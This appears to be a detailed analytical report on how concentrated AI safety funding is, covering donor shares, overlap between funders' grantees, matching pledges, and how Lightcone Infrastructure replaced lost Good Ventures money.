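Astralis Foundation has the strongest claim to a separate donor base. It says that it pools money from "well over a dozen donors across several countries" and that none of them dominates. It turns down donations from governments, from the big AI developers and the people who work for them, and from any political party involved in AI policy. In its first 18 months it raised and spent more than $30 million on more than 15 grantees, including the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. Astralis doesn't list its donors' individual contributions, so outsiders can't check whether any of them dominates. Some of its donors may also give to the other funds.

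Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million in 2026 but isn't looking for donations, which suggests it already has a large endowment or a committed donor. It is separate from Astralis, but the two sometimes work together. In autumn 2026 they announced a joint call for work on how "middle powers", meaning countries other than the United States and China, can help make AI safer. The call combines money from both funders, and each applicant gets one decision. According to Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, the call has about $10 million, and most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million.

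Jan Beckers has committed €50 million to the GTR AI Safety Fund over three to seven years, or about €7–17 million a year. The foundation behind the fund has supported organizations since 2023, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The fund adds a new original donor to the field. It invites other funders to join, but so far it depends entirely on one family's money.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs a larger and more mixed pool, the Alignment Project. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million and had reached £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 grantees, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The 15 named partners fall into several groups:

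- public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, such as UK Research and Innovation
- the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI
- philanthropic or private funders, such as Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund

Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures is on the list, so the Alignment Project is the clearest case of a sizeable AI safety program that doesn't visibly rely on Moskovitz's funding. It also brings in government money, which barely appears in Manifund's table.

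However, the fifteen partners may have contributed very different amounts. The only published amount is OpenAI's £5.6 million, or 21 percent of the total. The effective number of funders would be about 11 if the other 14 partners gave equal amounts, but only about 1.5 if one of them gave nearly all the rest (own calculations).

Funding from AI companies raises a different problem, because the Alignment Project pays for research on how to control systems that some of its own backers build. UK AISI and outside reviewers assessed the proposals, which probably limits the companies' influence over particular grants, but the size of the next round may depend on whether the companies keep contributing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had a similar mix of backers for its smaller AI Safety Fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI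 alongside philanthropic partners, including Schmidt Sciences and, again, Jaan Tallinn. The fund had just over $10 million and now appears to be winding down.

### Concentration by original donor

If all of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 comes from Good Ventures, counting money by original donor gives Moskovitz $1,034 million, or 56 percent of the total. This includes his $29 million through SFF and $5 million through Lightcone Commons. Counting this way also combines Tallinn's money in the two funds into one entry, and the effective number falls from 3.03 to 2.87. Removing BlueDot's row, on the assumption that all its grants are Coefficient Giving money already counted, lowers it to 2.83 (own calculations).

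Coefficient Giving's outside donors, who provided about a fifth of its total giving in 2025, could easily reverse this. If they also provide a fifth of its AI money in 2026, and each is fairly small, Good Ventures and Moskovitz together supply 45 percent and the effective number rises to 4.2 (own calculations). This is only an illustration, because outside donors may favor some causes much more than others.

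Public figures allow only rough limits on donor concentration in 2025. If none of the $200 million went to AI, Good Ventures supplied all of the $409 million in Manifund's table, and the effective number stays at 1.85. If all of it went to AI, Good Ventures supplied about $209 million, or 37 percent of the field's total. The effective number would then be 3.6 if one other donor gave the whole $200 million and 6.4 if many small donors did (own calculations). Neither extreme is likely, but the range is too wide for a precise estimate.

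Most of the smaller funds' donors are anonymous, but this matters very little by comparison. Longview, Astralis and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund all distribute money from several donors. The 2026 number is 3.03 when counted by fund, and it would rise to at most 3.18 if each of these three were split into any number of small donors (own calculation).

Separate donors may still be exposed to the same risk. Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked what would happen to the field's funding if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter on the draft reported a 10 percent estimate for such a fall from Anthropic's model Claude, but would personally have guessed higher.

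The OpenAI Foundation's exposure is clear because its main asset is its stake in OpenAI. Together with Moskovitz and Tallinn, it accounts for about 72 percent of expected giving in 2026, if all of Coefficient Giving's money again counts as Good Ventures' (own calculation). New donors may make this worse. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of money depended on two AI companies going public. Anthropic has since done so, according to Chen. When its employees start giving on a large scale, there will be many more original donors, but most of their fortunes will depend on Anthropic's share price.

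Another of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might also slow AI progress and make safety work less urgent. That might soften the effect on the field as a whole, but organizations would still have to pay salaries in the meantime.

### Moskovitz's money and other people's evaluators

Counting by original donor treats money that Moskovitz gives through SFF the same as money from Coefficient Giving, though the two can be very different for a grantee. Coefficient Giving's staff investigate most of their grants themselves, while SFF's 2026 round used twelve part-time evaluators in three tracks. An organization that Coefficient Giving's staff have turned down can apply to SFF for a new evaluation, and some of the money may still be Moskovitz's.

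The Survival and Flourishing Fund said in 2023 that its process generally favors projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone likes fairly well. This should help unusual projects more than an extra committee that needed broad agreement would.

Moskovitz keeps control in the process. Funders in the S-process choose how much to rely on each evaluator, and in 2023 they could also adjust the final amounts. SFF had expected its Freedom Track to distribute $2–4 million in 2026, but the track received $31.2 million, half of the round. The difference presumably reflects the funders' preferences as well as the evaluators' enthusiasm.

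Applications that evaluators recommend can also go unfunded. Ethan Ashkie, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that organizes the rounds, acknowledged in September that it had not proceeded with some of them. The funders also refused to pay the rest of the amount recommended for John Wentworth. A grantee that has lost the confidence of Coefficient Giving's staff can try SFF, but one that has offended Moskovitz personally may lose access to his money through both.

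Lightcone Commons gives funders less power over one another, because no funder or evaluator can block a grant that another funder wants to make. Tallinn could pay for a project that Moskovitz dislikes, for example. Moskovitz can still decide which evaluators to follow, or ignore them all and choose projects directly. The evaluators have a financial reason to keep funders' trust, because they receive 2 percent of the money given on their recommendations. If Moskovitz gave his whole $5 million that way, they would earn about $100,000 (own calculation).

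SFF and Lightcone Commons share some evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he took part in SFF four times before joining the platform's first round. Scott Alexander evaluated for SFF in 2024, and Nate Soares in 2025. By November, Lightcone Commons had confirmed 15 evaluators, including Alexander, Soares and Lowe Lundin, the head of the Transformative AI Fund. Someone who applies to all three funds may therefore be assessed by some of the same people more than once.

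Moskovitz's $34 million through SFF and Lightcone Commons is still small next to Coefficient Giving's budget, and is about 3 percent of the $1,034 million linked to him in 2026 (own calculation). But the $29 million that went through SFF is nearly half of what SFF recommended in its Main Round, so SFF would return to roughly its 2025 size if he withdrew.

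## How many organizations have more than one funder

A charity usually closes because its main funder has left and nobody else can cover its costs, rather than because the field's money is concentrated, so the number of funders behind each organization matters too. Nobody seems to have published a count for AI safety. An analyst could produce one from Manifund's Trace database, which is available as a downloadable file and in which Manifund has waived its compilation rights. The analyst would first have to match thousands of grants by hand and choose a measure, which can change the answer from most organizations having more than one funder to hardly any.

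### Four measures

Grantee overlap between two funders, A and B, gives two measures, one for each funder's list of grantees. Two more take account of money:

- dollar-weighted overlap of A with B = (A's dollars to shared grantees) ÷ (all of A's dollars), and the same for B
- dependence of an organization = (income from its largest funder) ÷ (its total income)

Ten invented organizations show how far these can diverge. A large fund gives $30 million and a small one gives $2 million.

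| Organizations | From the large fund | From the small fund | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven organizations | $4m each | nothing | 100% |
| Harbor | $1m | $0.5m | 67% |
| Quarry | $1m | $0.5m | 67% |
| Meadow | nothing | $1m | 100% |

The small fund shares two of its three grantees with the large fund, an overlap of 67 percent. Those two are 22 percent of the large fund's nine grantees. Weighted by dollars, the overlap falls to 50 percent for the small fund and 7 percent for the large one. The small fund's manager could accurately report that most of its grantees have another funder, while the large fund's manager could report that few do.

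Neither manager's figure measures how much a grantee would lose if a funder left. Harbor and Quarry both count as shared, yet each would lose two-thirds of its income without the large fund. Meadow has never received money from the large fund, but it depends on a smaller funder as much as the first seven grantees depend on the large one.

Manifund counts 232 grants from 2025 on Coefficient Giving's two public lists, against 88 in SFF's 2025 round. If each funder gave every grant to a different organization, SFF could have supported at most 38 percent of Coefficient Giving's grantees that year, even if all of SFF's grantees were also Coefficient Giving's (own calculation). The true ceiling is probably somewhat higher, because some organizations get several grants in a year.

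### Twenty of SFF's grantees

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published the amounts from its 2025 round, which makes the round useful for finding overlap. The 20 largest recommendations total $20.1 million, or 58 percent of the round's $34.33 million (own calculation). The table compares them with direct grants from Coefficient Giving, including those made under its former name, Open Philanthropy. "Recent" means an award in 2024 or 2025, "none known" means no direct grant has been found, and "not established" means one may well exist.

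| Organization | SFF, 2025 | Coefficient Giving, ever | Recent | A known grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2.04m | none known | none known | |
| AI Policy Institute | $1.64m | not established | not established | |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $1.61m | yes | none known | $7.7m over two years, 2020 |
| SecureDNA | $1.50m | none known | none known | |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1.31m | yes | borderline | $2.96m over two years, October 2023 |
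| Palisade Research | $1.13m | yes | yes | $1.68m, 2024 |
| RAND Technology and Security Policy Center | $1.02m | yes, for RAND as a whole | not established | $5m, date not established |
| PIBBSS | $1.01m | yes | yes | $1.69m, April 2025 |
| FAR.AI | $0.92m | yes | yes | $28.7m over three years, September 2025 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $0.78m | yes | not established | amount not established |
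| Foundation for American Innovation | $0.78m | yes | yes | $0.42m, July 2024 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $0.77m | not established | not established | |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | $0.76m | yes | not established | grants before 2024 |
| SecureBio | $0.75m | yes | yes | $4m over three years, November 2024 |
| Metaculus | $0.75m | not established | not established | |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $0.72m | not established | not established | |
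| ACS Research | $0.71m | not established | not established | |
| Ovelle Bio | $0.67m | not established | not established | |
| Civic AI Security Program (CivAI) | $0.60m | not established | not established | |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $0.59m | not established | not established | |

Ten of the 20 SFF grantees in this sample have received money from Coefficient Giving at some time, and eight more may have, so the overlap is between 50 and 90 percent. For recent Coefficient Giving grants, five organizations clearly qualify and twelve more might, so the range is 25 to 85 percent. An undiscovered grant to an organization marked "none known" would raise the upper limits. The ten confirmed organizations received 50 percent of the sample's SFF money, and the five with recent Coefficient Giving grants received 23 percent (own calculations).

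These percentages cover only the 20 organizations with the largest SFF recommendations, which aren't a random sample of SFF's grantees. Overlap among the other grantees could be higher or lower. Bigger organizations can probably spare more staff time to approach several funders, but SFF's evaluators may have recommended large sums for some groups because Coefficient Giving wouldn't fund them.

Not all 20 organizations work mainly on AI. SecureBio and SecureDNA work on preventing pandemics, and Ovelle Bio is a biotechnology company. Of the other 17, nine have received a grant from Coefficient Giving at some time, four of them recently (own calculation).

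Some of the confirmed cases also show only weak overlap. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, counts as a recent shared grantee only because of a $423,500 grant in July 2024. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* describes it as an "exit grant", a funder's last payment to a grantee. SFF recommended $777,000 for the think tank the following year, so it may have been replacing Coefficient Giving more than joining it.

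Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, is hard to classify for a similar reason. Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure* records $2.96 million of support in October 2023, just outside the window, but the money was for two years, so it probably paid for some work in 2025. Of that, $370,000 was an exit grant for everything Lightcone did apart from LessWrong and exploratory new projects. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* records an earlier pair of grants worth $4.5 million, also over two years.

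RAND as a whole, a large research institute, is a shared grantee of Open Philanthropy and SFF, but the one center within it that SFF funded may not be. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5 million to spend at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny, who divided it among several initiatives. It isn't clear that the center got any of that money.

An analyst could count SecureDNA as a shared grantee without evidence that it is one. SecureDNA screens orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from obtaining dangerous sequences. SFF funds it through SecureBio, which has large grants from Coefficient Giving, so anyone who matched the receiving charities would mark SecureDNA as shared. Good Ventures lists an $890,000 grant for research on this kind of screening at the MIT Media Lab and three other institutions, but the entry doesn't name SecureDNA.

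Two funders may also pay the same organization for different things. Coefficient Giving's $1.69 million grant to PIBBSS was for a summer fellowship in which academics study parallels between natural and artificial intelligence, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS*. SFF's recommendation was for general support, which PIBBSS can spend as it likes. PIBBSS could therefore use SFF's money to keep the fellowship going if Coefficient Giving stopped paying for it, but couldn't simply move the fellowship money to its other work if SFF left.

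### Pledges that require a second funder

SFF also encourages overlap through matching pledges, which it introduced in its 2025 round. The stated goals include more diverse funding and more independence for grantees. Organizations could choose how much SFF would give them for each outside dollar, from 25 cents to $4. Accepting a pledge also improved an organization's evaluation, because the algorithm credited the outside money it would need to raise.

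Eleven of the 20 organizations have pledges, worth $6.5 million in all. To collect the full amount, they would have to raise about $12.1 million elsewhere (own calculations). GovAI and FAR.AI both chose the lowest rate, so GovAI needs almost $2.8 million from others to collect its $696,000, and FAR.AI needs almost $2.9 million to collect its $719,000.

An organization that claims such a pledge in full must have at least one other source of money, and at the lowest rate that money must be four times SFF's pledge. The second funder need not be new, because SFF asks in its announcement only for outside donations, which might come from a funder the organization already relies on. The low rates are also a poor test of independence, since they are safest for organizations that already expect a large grant from somebody else.

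### How much the second funder pays

The two funders gave very uneven amounts to the five organizations with confirmed recent grants from both. The last column divides Coefficient Giving's funding by SFF's (own calculations).

| Organization | SFF, 2025 | Part that needs matching | Coefficient Giving, 2024–25 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $0.92m | $0.72m | $35.3m | 38 |
| SecureBio | $0.75m | none | $7.4m | 10 |
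| PIBBSS | $1.01m | $0.99m | $1.7m | 1.7 |
| Palisade Research | $1.13m | $0.93m | $1.7m | 1.5 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $0.78m | none | $0.4m | 0.5 |

FAR.AI's figure combines the three-year research grant in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* with $6.65 million over two years for events and other fieldbuilding, which Longterm Wiki lists separately. SecureBio's figure combines the $4 million in Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio* with $3.43 million for pandemic early warning in Good Ventures' *SecureBio*. Counting multi-year grants in full makes the ratios too high if SFF gives again every year. Spread over their terms, FAR.AI's two grants come to about $12.9 million a year, still 14 times SFF's recommendation (own calculation).

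SFF could not keep FAR.AI running near its present size. SFF's full recommendation would have covered 11 percent of FAR.AI's 2024 expenses, and the part without a matching condition would have covered only 2 percent (own calculations). FAR.AI's savings would cover its expenses for much longer than SFF's recommendation would.

Palisade Research, which studies how AI systems might be used for hacking, deception and persuasion, is in a better position. Impala's *Palisade Research* puts the organization's 2024 operating budget at around $1.5 million and its net assets at $2.3 million. The $1.68 million in Open Philanthropy's *Palisade Research General Support* would have covered more than a year of that budget on its own. But Grantable's *Palisade Research* lists seven other grantmakers that together gave about $1.66 million in 2024, led by Founders Pledge with $726,000.

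Three of the seven donors on that list manage donor-advised funds, so their gifts could include some of Open Philanthropy's grant. The other four gave enough to cover 82 percent of Palisade's 2024 budget (own calculation). With that money and its savings, Palisade could probably have survived that year without Open Philanthropy. In 2025, SFF's money alone would not have been enough unless Palisade met the matching condition, since only $205,000 of SFF's recommendation came without one. If Palisade has since grown, the same donors will cover a smaller share of its costs.

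An organization can gain a funder and still become more dependent on a single one. The research group Timaeus received $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors in August 2023 and $455,000 from SFF that fall, according to *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026). SFF supplied 76 percent of this early money. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave Timaeus two grants, of $2 million and $1.5 million, while SFF recommended $276,000, much of it as a matching pledge. Coefficient Giving supplied at least 93 percent of that year's total from the two funders (own calculations).

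The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters in newsrooms such as Bloomberg and the Guardian and pays their salaries, has the longest list of known funders in the sample. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists eleven, including Coefficient Giving, SFF, the Future of Life Institute and several individuals and family foundations. The list doesn't include amounts, so Tarbell could be the most diversified of the 20 organizations or nearly as dependent on a single funder as FAR.AI.

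Outsiders may not see separate funders as independent. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* names four of Tarbell's funders, including Open Philanthropy and SFF, and treats them as a single network with a shared concern about AI. Tarbell can therefore still be accused of taking all its money from one camp, even though it has several funders.

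### Epoch AI, Redwood Research and matched gifts

Few other funders could replace Coefficient Giving's money for its largest grantees. Its $68 million renewal for Epoch AI averages $22.7 million a year. Coefficient Giving says the renewal is more than double its total support over the previous four years, which therefore averaged less than $8.5 million a year. Redwood Research's grant of more than $70 million over two years averages at least $35 million a year, slightly more than SFF recommended for all its grantees in 2025 (own calculations). SFF's published 2025 recommendations include neither organization.

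These figures cover only Coefficient Giving's grants, so they don't show what share of Epoch's or Redwood's budget it provides. A grant the size of SFF's largest 2025 recommendation, which was to the AI Futures Project, would replace 9 percent of one year of Epoch's grant and less than 6 percent of one year of Redwood's (own calculations). Macroscopic makes grants of up to $15 million, so several funders of that size could together sustain Redwood, but each would have to make Redwood one of its largest grantees.

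A second funder could keep an organization running without replacing the whole grant. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, so perhaps a third of the new money, $7–8 million a year, would sustain it at about its previous size (own calculation). Epoch would still have to dismiss many of the people it is now hiring.

Open Philanthropy has also tried to bring in other donors, but its offer to match their gifts to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, could make the think tank more dependent on it than the same gifts would without a match. Open Philanthropy gave the think tank £4 million over three years and promised to match other donors' gifts one for one, up to another £3 million. If others give the full £3 million, Open Philanthropy will provide £7 million of the £10 million total, or 70 percent. Without the match, its share would have been 57 percent (own calculations).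 The match does give the think tank more money, and it may well attract gifts that nobody would otherwise have made.

### The arithmetic limit

If one funder supplies most of a field's money, its grantees can't all become independent of it at once. Suppose organization *i* has income *Iᵢ*, of which *cᵢ* comes from that funder. The organization's dependence on the funder is *cᵢ* ÷ *Iᵢ*. To average this over the field by dollars, weight each organization by its share of total income, *I*:

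average dependence = Σ (*Iᵢ* ÷ *I*) × (*cᵢ* ÷ *Iᵢ*) = Σ *cᵢ* ÷ *I* = *s*

The individual incomes cancel out, leaving *s*, the funder's share of all the money. In the invented example, the large fund gives $30 million of $32 million, so average dependence on it is 94 percent. If Harbor persuades the small fund to pay for all of Harbor's work, the small fund has less to give Quarry or Meadow. As long as both funds still give the same totals, with the large fund spending elsewhere what it saves on Harbor, the average stays at 94 percent.

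In AI safety, Coefficient Giving's share of funding, *s*, was about 72 percent in 2025. Most organizations could still receive nothing from it, because *s* is an average over dollars, not organizations. In a hypothetical field with $100 million, the main funder might give $7.2 million to each of ten organizations while other donors give $200,000 to each of 140 small groups. Average dependence on the main funder, weighted by dollars, would be 72 percent, but 93 percent of the organizations would receive nothing from it.

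Large organizations have some room too. Let *x* be the share of the field's income that belongs to organizations whose dependence on the main funder is no higher than *t*. To make *x* as large as possible, put all of these organizations exactly at *t* and let everyone else depend on the main funder completely:

*s* = *t* × *x* + (1 − *x*), so *x* = (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *t*)

With *s* at 72 percent and *t* at 50 percent, *x* is 56 percent. Organizations with 56 percent of the field's income could therefore each keep Coefficient Giving's share of their budget to half, provided that Coefficient Giving fully funded the rest. If *s* fell to 54 percent, as the 2026 forecasts imply, *x* would rise to 92 percent (own calculations).

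In practice, the field will fall well short of these maximums, because smaller funders spend some of their money on organizations that Coefficient Giving doesn't fund at all. They have to choose between paying for work that Coefficient Giving rejects and making the organizations it already supports, such as FAR.AI, less dependent on it.

### The dispute over whether large organizations can diversify

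Some people in effective altruism have concluded from the same arithmetic that diversification is nearly impossible for larger organizations. According to a late 2024 post on the movement's forum, Open Philanthropy provided an estimated $691 million of about $778 million in effective altruism funding in 2023, or 89 percent. On this view, organizations with budgets below $500,000 can find a mix of donors because such small organizations barely affect the average. Diversifying is harder for those with budgets of $500,000 to $5 million and basically impossible for those above $5 million.

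The last claim is too strong. Even with *s* at 89 percent, organizations with 22 percent of the field's income could get only half of their budgets from Open Philanthropy (own calculation), and some of them could be large. Such organizations could not receive most of the field's money, but the forum argument did include the caveat that particular organizations might succeed where the movement as a whole couldn't.

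The 89 percent is also an estimate for all of the movement's causes, including global health and animal welfare, so it doesn't measure Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding. It depends heavily on which donors count as part of the movement. The calculation left out $318 million from GiveWell, partly because many of GiveWell's donors don't see themselves as effective altruists and partly because Open Philanthropy's own gifts to GiveWell might be counted twice. Adding the whole amount would lower Open Philanthropy's share to 63 percent (own calculation). The right figure is probably between the two.

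Critics replied that the estimate also left out other outside money. One pointed out that many donors fund causes the movement cares about without belonging to it, and gave rough figures for one donation platform totaling at least $34 million in a year. The estimate had included only $15 million for all individual donors. Substituting the larger number lowers the share only from 89 to 87 percent (own calculation). The argument's defender similarly said that adding another institutional funder the size of SFF would lower the share to about 85 percent.

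Another objection, which is harder to quantify, is that a grant from Open Philanthropy makes an organization look central to the movement, so people are more likely to include it when they add up the movement's money. They may leave out similar teams funded by governments or by donors who avoid the effective altruism label. A list compiled this way will exaggerate dependence on Open Philanthropy even if every amount on it is correct.

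The same problem affects AI safety, where the available totals count mainly philanthropic grants. The limit applies exactly only if *s* covers all of the grantees' income. RAND gets most of its money from government research contracts, so a $5 million gift makes it far less dependent on Coefficient Giving than a list of charitable grants would suggest. For a small nonprofit with no contracts or customers, such a list may cover nearly all of its income.

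An organization can also reduce its dependence without finding a new philanthropist. If half of its income comes from Open Philanthropy, it could halve its budget and do without that money, but it would have to cut much of its work. It could also sell services to bring in money from outside the field, though it might then drift toward whatever customers will pay for. The forum argument was for some budget cuts, some sale of services and a longer-term search for new donors, but its conclusion was that most organizations should accept their dependence because the drawbacks of the alternatives would be too great. Accepting dependence is reasonable if the main funder is likely to stay, but much riskier if it might leave at short notice.

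## What happened to organizations Open Philanthropy declined or stopped funding

Open Philanthropy has left grantees at short notice, and what they did next is better evidence about the smaller funders than any count of shared grantees. Overlap only tells us that two funders paid the same organization. It doesn't tell us whether the second would have paid more if the first had stopped. A withdrawal puts that to the test, and the *replacement rate* expresses the result as one number:

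replacement rate = (new money from other funders each year) ÷ (money lost each year)

The replacement rate includes only new money from other funders. Suppose Larkfield, the invented organization that tests AI models, loses $1.6 million a year from Open Philanthropy. If the four families that fund it keep giving the same $400,000, the rate is zero. If they raise their gifts to $1.2 million, the new money is $800,000 and the rate is 50 percent.

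This test can miss failures because they leave few records. Suppose ten organizations of equal size lose their main grant. Six replace 80 percent of it and survive, while four close without telling anyone. A researcher who finds only the survivors will report a replacement rate of 80 percent, when the rate for all ten is 48 percent. Projects that never started are even harder to find. Someone who hears that Open Philanthropy won't fund a certain kind of work and takes a job elsewhere won't appear in any grant list.

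There is also some bias in the other direction, because an organization in trouble writes a public appeal, while one that easily replaces a lost grant has no reason to mention it. The first bias is probably larger, so the cases below likely make lost grants look easier to replace than they are.

### Good Ventures' exits in 2024

In mid-2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5 percent of its yearly giving. It still planned to give more in its existing areas, but by default it would not enter new ones in the near term. It said it wanted a more manageable number of strategies that its leaders believed in and had the time and energy to engage with.

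Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, estimated later that year that Good Ventures was giving about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice. On that estimate, the exits could have been worth up to 5% of the total, or $30 million a year (own calculation), nearly as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in all of 2025. Much of the money had gone to causes other than AI.

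Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote about the decision on the Effective Altruism Forum and apologized to the affected grantees for the surprise. He called heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk and said Open Philanthropy would speed up its work with other donors. He named only one affected area, research on whether digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences) deserve moral consideration. Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to explore this area, so Good Ventures was mostly declining to enter it rather than leaving it.

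Readers pieced together the other excluded areas from what grantees had heard. Their list included wild animals, farmed invertebrates such as shrimp, gene editing, and work to build up the rationalist community, the group around the discussion site LessWrong that produced much of the early writing on AI risk. One reader asked how new donors could fill gaps that nobody had named.

Dustin Moskovitz answered many of the comments himself. He said that every area he funded used up his energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of to spare than money. He objected repeatedly when people reduced this to a fear of bad publicity. For example, he wasn't convinced that insects were a better use of money than chickens, cows or pigs, and wanted someone who felt strongly about them to take over.

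He had first tried narrower cuts but couldn't tell, when a grant was made, whether he would later regret it. He also didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to leave the choice to its staff. Berger confirmed that Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy, had made the decision. Habryka said the change would stop staff from making a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants and called it a huge shift. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but considered "huge" a matter of judgment.

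Habryka objected mainly to the word "sub-causes". He argued that if a funder leaves one area, an organization that works in two should still be able to get money for the other. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures was still funding heavily, yet Lightcone could no longer get anything. Habryka therefore described the policy as a blacklist of certain methods, associations and conclusions. Moskovitz replied that he had needed a broad policy to get rid of the problems. Habryka accepted this as a fair summary and said the announcement could have been clearer, though he wouldn't have called it lying.

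Another donor who took the announcement's wording at face value would have looked for neglected topics, and could easily have missed an AI safety organization that had lost all its Good Ventures money because of one part of its work.

On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures had partly reversed the decision and was again willing to support work on digital minds, about 15 months after ruling it out. Good Ventures would also consider, case by case, more right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-run future. Open Philanthropy didn't mention invertebrates, wild animals or the rationalist community in the update. It didn't consider the reversal a big change, because by then it was sending more recommendations to other donors.

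### How Lightcone lost its largest funders

Lightcone is the best-documented case because Habryka has published long accounts of its finances. It runs LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley. It also built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about how advanced AI might develop.

From September 2022, Open Philanthropy supported all of Lightcone Infrastructure, including offices for other researchers, at $2.25 million a year. The October 2023 award was about a third smaller, at $1.48 million a year (own calculations). Except for the $370,000 exit grant, it was restricted to LessWrong and exploratory new projects, according to Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023*.

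Lightcone lost Open Philanthropy's support in two steps, the first of which came months before Good Ventures announced its exits. Habryka recalled that after six months of delays, Open Philanthropy told him "out of the blue" that it would fund only LessWrong. The 2024 decision then ruled out further funding for LessWrong too.

Open Philanthropy's staff showed little sign of thinking LessWrong was a poor use of money. In 2020 they surveyed about 200 people they thought were doing promising work on catastrophic risks and asked what had helped them. From the answers, they roughly estimated that LessWrong cost $46 per unit of impact, compared with $88 for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum. Only SPARC, a mostly volunteer-run program, did better, at $9.

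Eli Rose, who had worked on several of the grants to Lightcone, later wrote that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been very good for the field. But he said Open Philanthropy never decided whether to renew Lightcone's funding, because Good Ventures left first, and he didn't know what it would have decided. He suspected that extra money did less good at LessWrong than at many other grantees, since its users write most of the content for free. Habryka's claim that past funders still consider Lightcone highly cost-effective is therefore mostly right about Lightcone's record, but it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy would have renewed the grant.

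Besides Open Philanthropy, Lightcone lost the FTX Future Fund, another of its three largest funders, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Lightcone returned about half of what it had received from the Future Fund and spent another 15 percent on legal fees.

The settlement with FTX's estate also reduced what Lightcone could get from its third large funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Jaan Tallinn and Survival and Flourishing Corp supplied $1.7 million for the settlement, partly as an advance on future gifts. Tallinn pays Lightcone only half of what SFF recommends until the deductions total $1.29 million. SFF recommended $1.31 million for Lightcone in 2025. If the deduction applied to all of it, Lightcone received at most about $655,000 in new money (own calculation).

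SFF's evaluators also have to recuse themselves from decisions about organizations they are too close to. Habryka estimated that about half of them have historically had to recuse themselves from decisions about Lightcone, because he and his colleagues are friends with many of the people SFF recruits. This lowers the amount SFF recommends. In a small field, the people most likely to appreciate an organization's work often know its staff too well to judge it.

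### Who paid for Lightcone afterwards

The first replacement funding came from individuals. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb each gave Lightcone $1 million. The writer Scott Alexander gave $100,000. Lightcone's annual spending still fell that year from about $8 million to about $3 million. Some of the drop was probably due to the end of the roughly $6 million renovation of Lighthaven.

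In late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and asked the public for $3 million to cover the next 12 months. Habryka said raising less than $2 million would probably mean closing or making very deep cuts. When the fundraiser ended on 19 January 2025, it had brought in just over $2.1 million, with another $100,000–200,000 expected. Lightcone had also put off a $1 million interest payment on Lighthaven.

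SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, a small fund for community projects, gave more in mid-2025, which let Lightcone make the late payment without a loan. Donations over the whole year matched Lightcone's net spending of $3.1 million, so other donors closed the gap about a year after Good Ventures' announcement.

Customers and staff also covered some of it, though grant databases won't show their contributions. Lighthaven earned about $1.8 million in 2024 and $3.2 million in 2025, which cut the campus's yearly loss from about $800,000 to $400,000. Habryka said his staff were taking large pay cuts.

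Lightcone had to raise money again the next winter. In *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*, Habryka (2025) wrote that it needed about $2 million for 2026 and that political or institutional constraints still kept many of its former funders from giving. If it raised less than $1.4 million, he expected Lightcone to shut down and start selling Lighthaven. SFF had offered to match donations at 25 percent, but the deduction for the FTX settlement halved the effective rate to 12.5 percent.

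By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's page on the donation site Every.org showed $1.46 million in donations. Manifund lists another $125,000 from three of its regrantors in December and January. Together these make $1.58 million, or 79 percent of what Lightcone needed, and SFF's match would add as much as $200,000 (own calculations). These figures exclude gifts made in other ways, so the true total may well have passed $2 million.

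Lauren Mangla, one of the regrantors, said she gave $50,000 partly because Lightcone has a harder time getting money from the usual funders. Thomas Larsen had given a similar reason for his $10,000 in June 2025.

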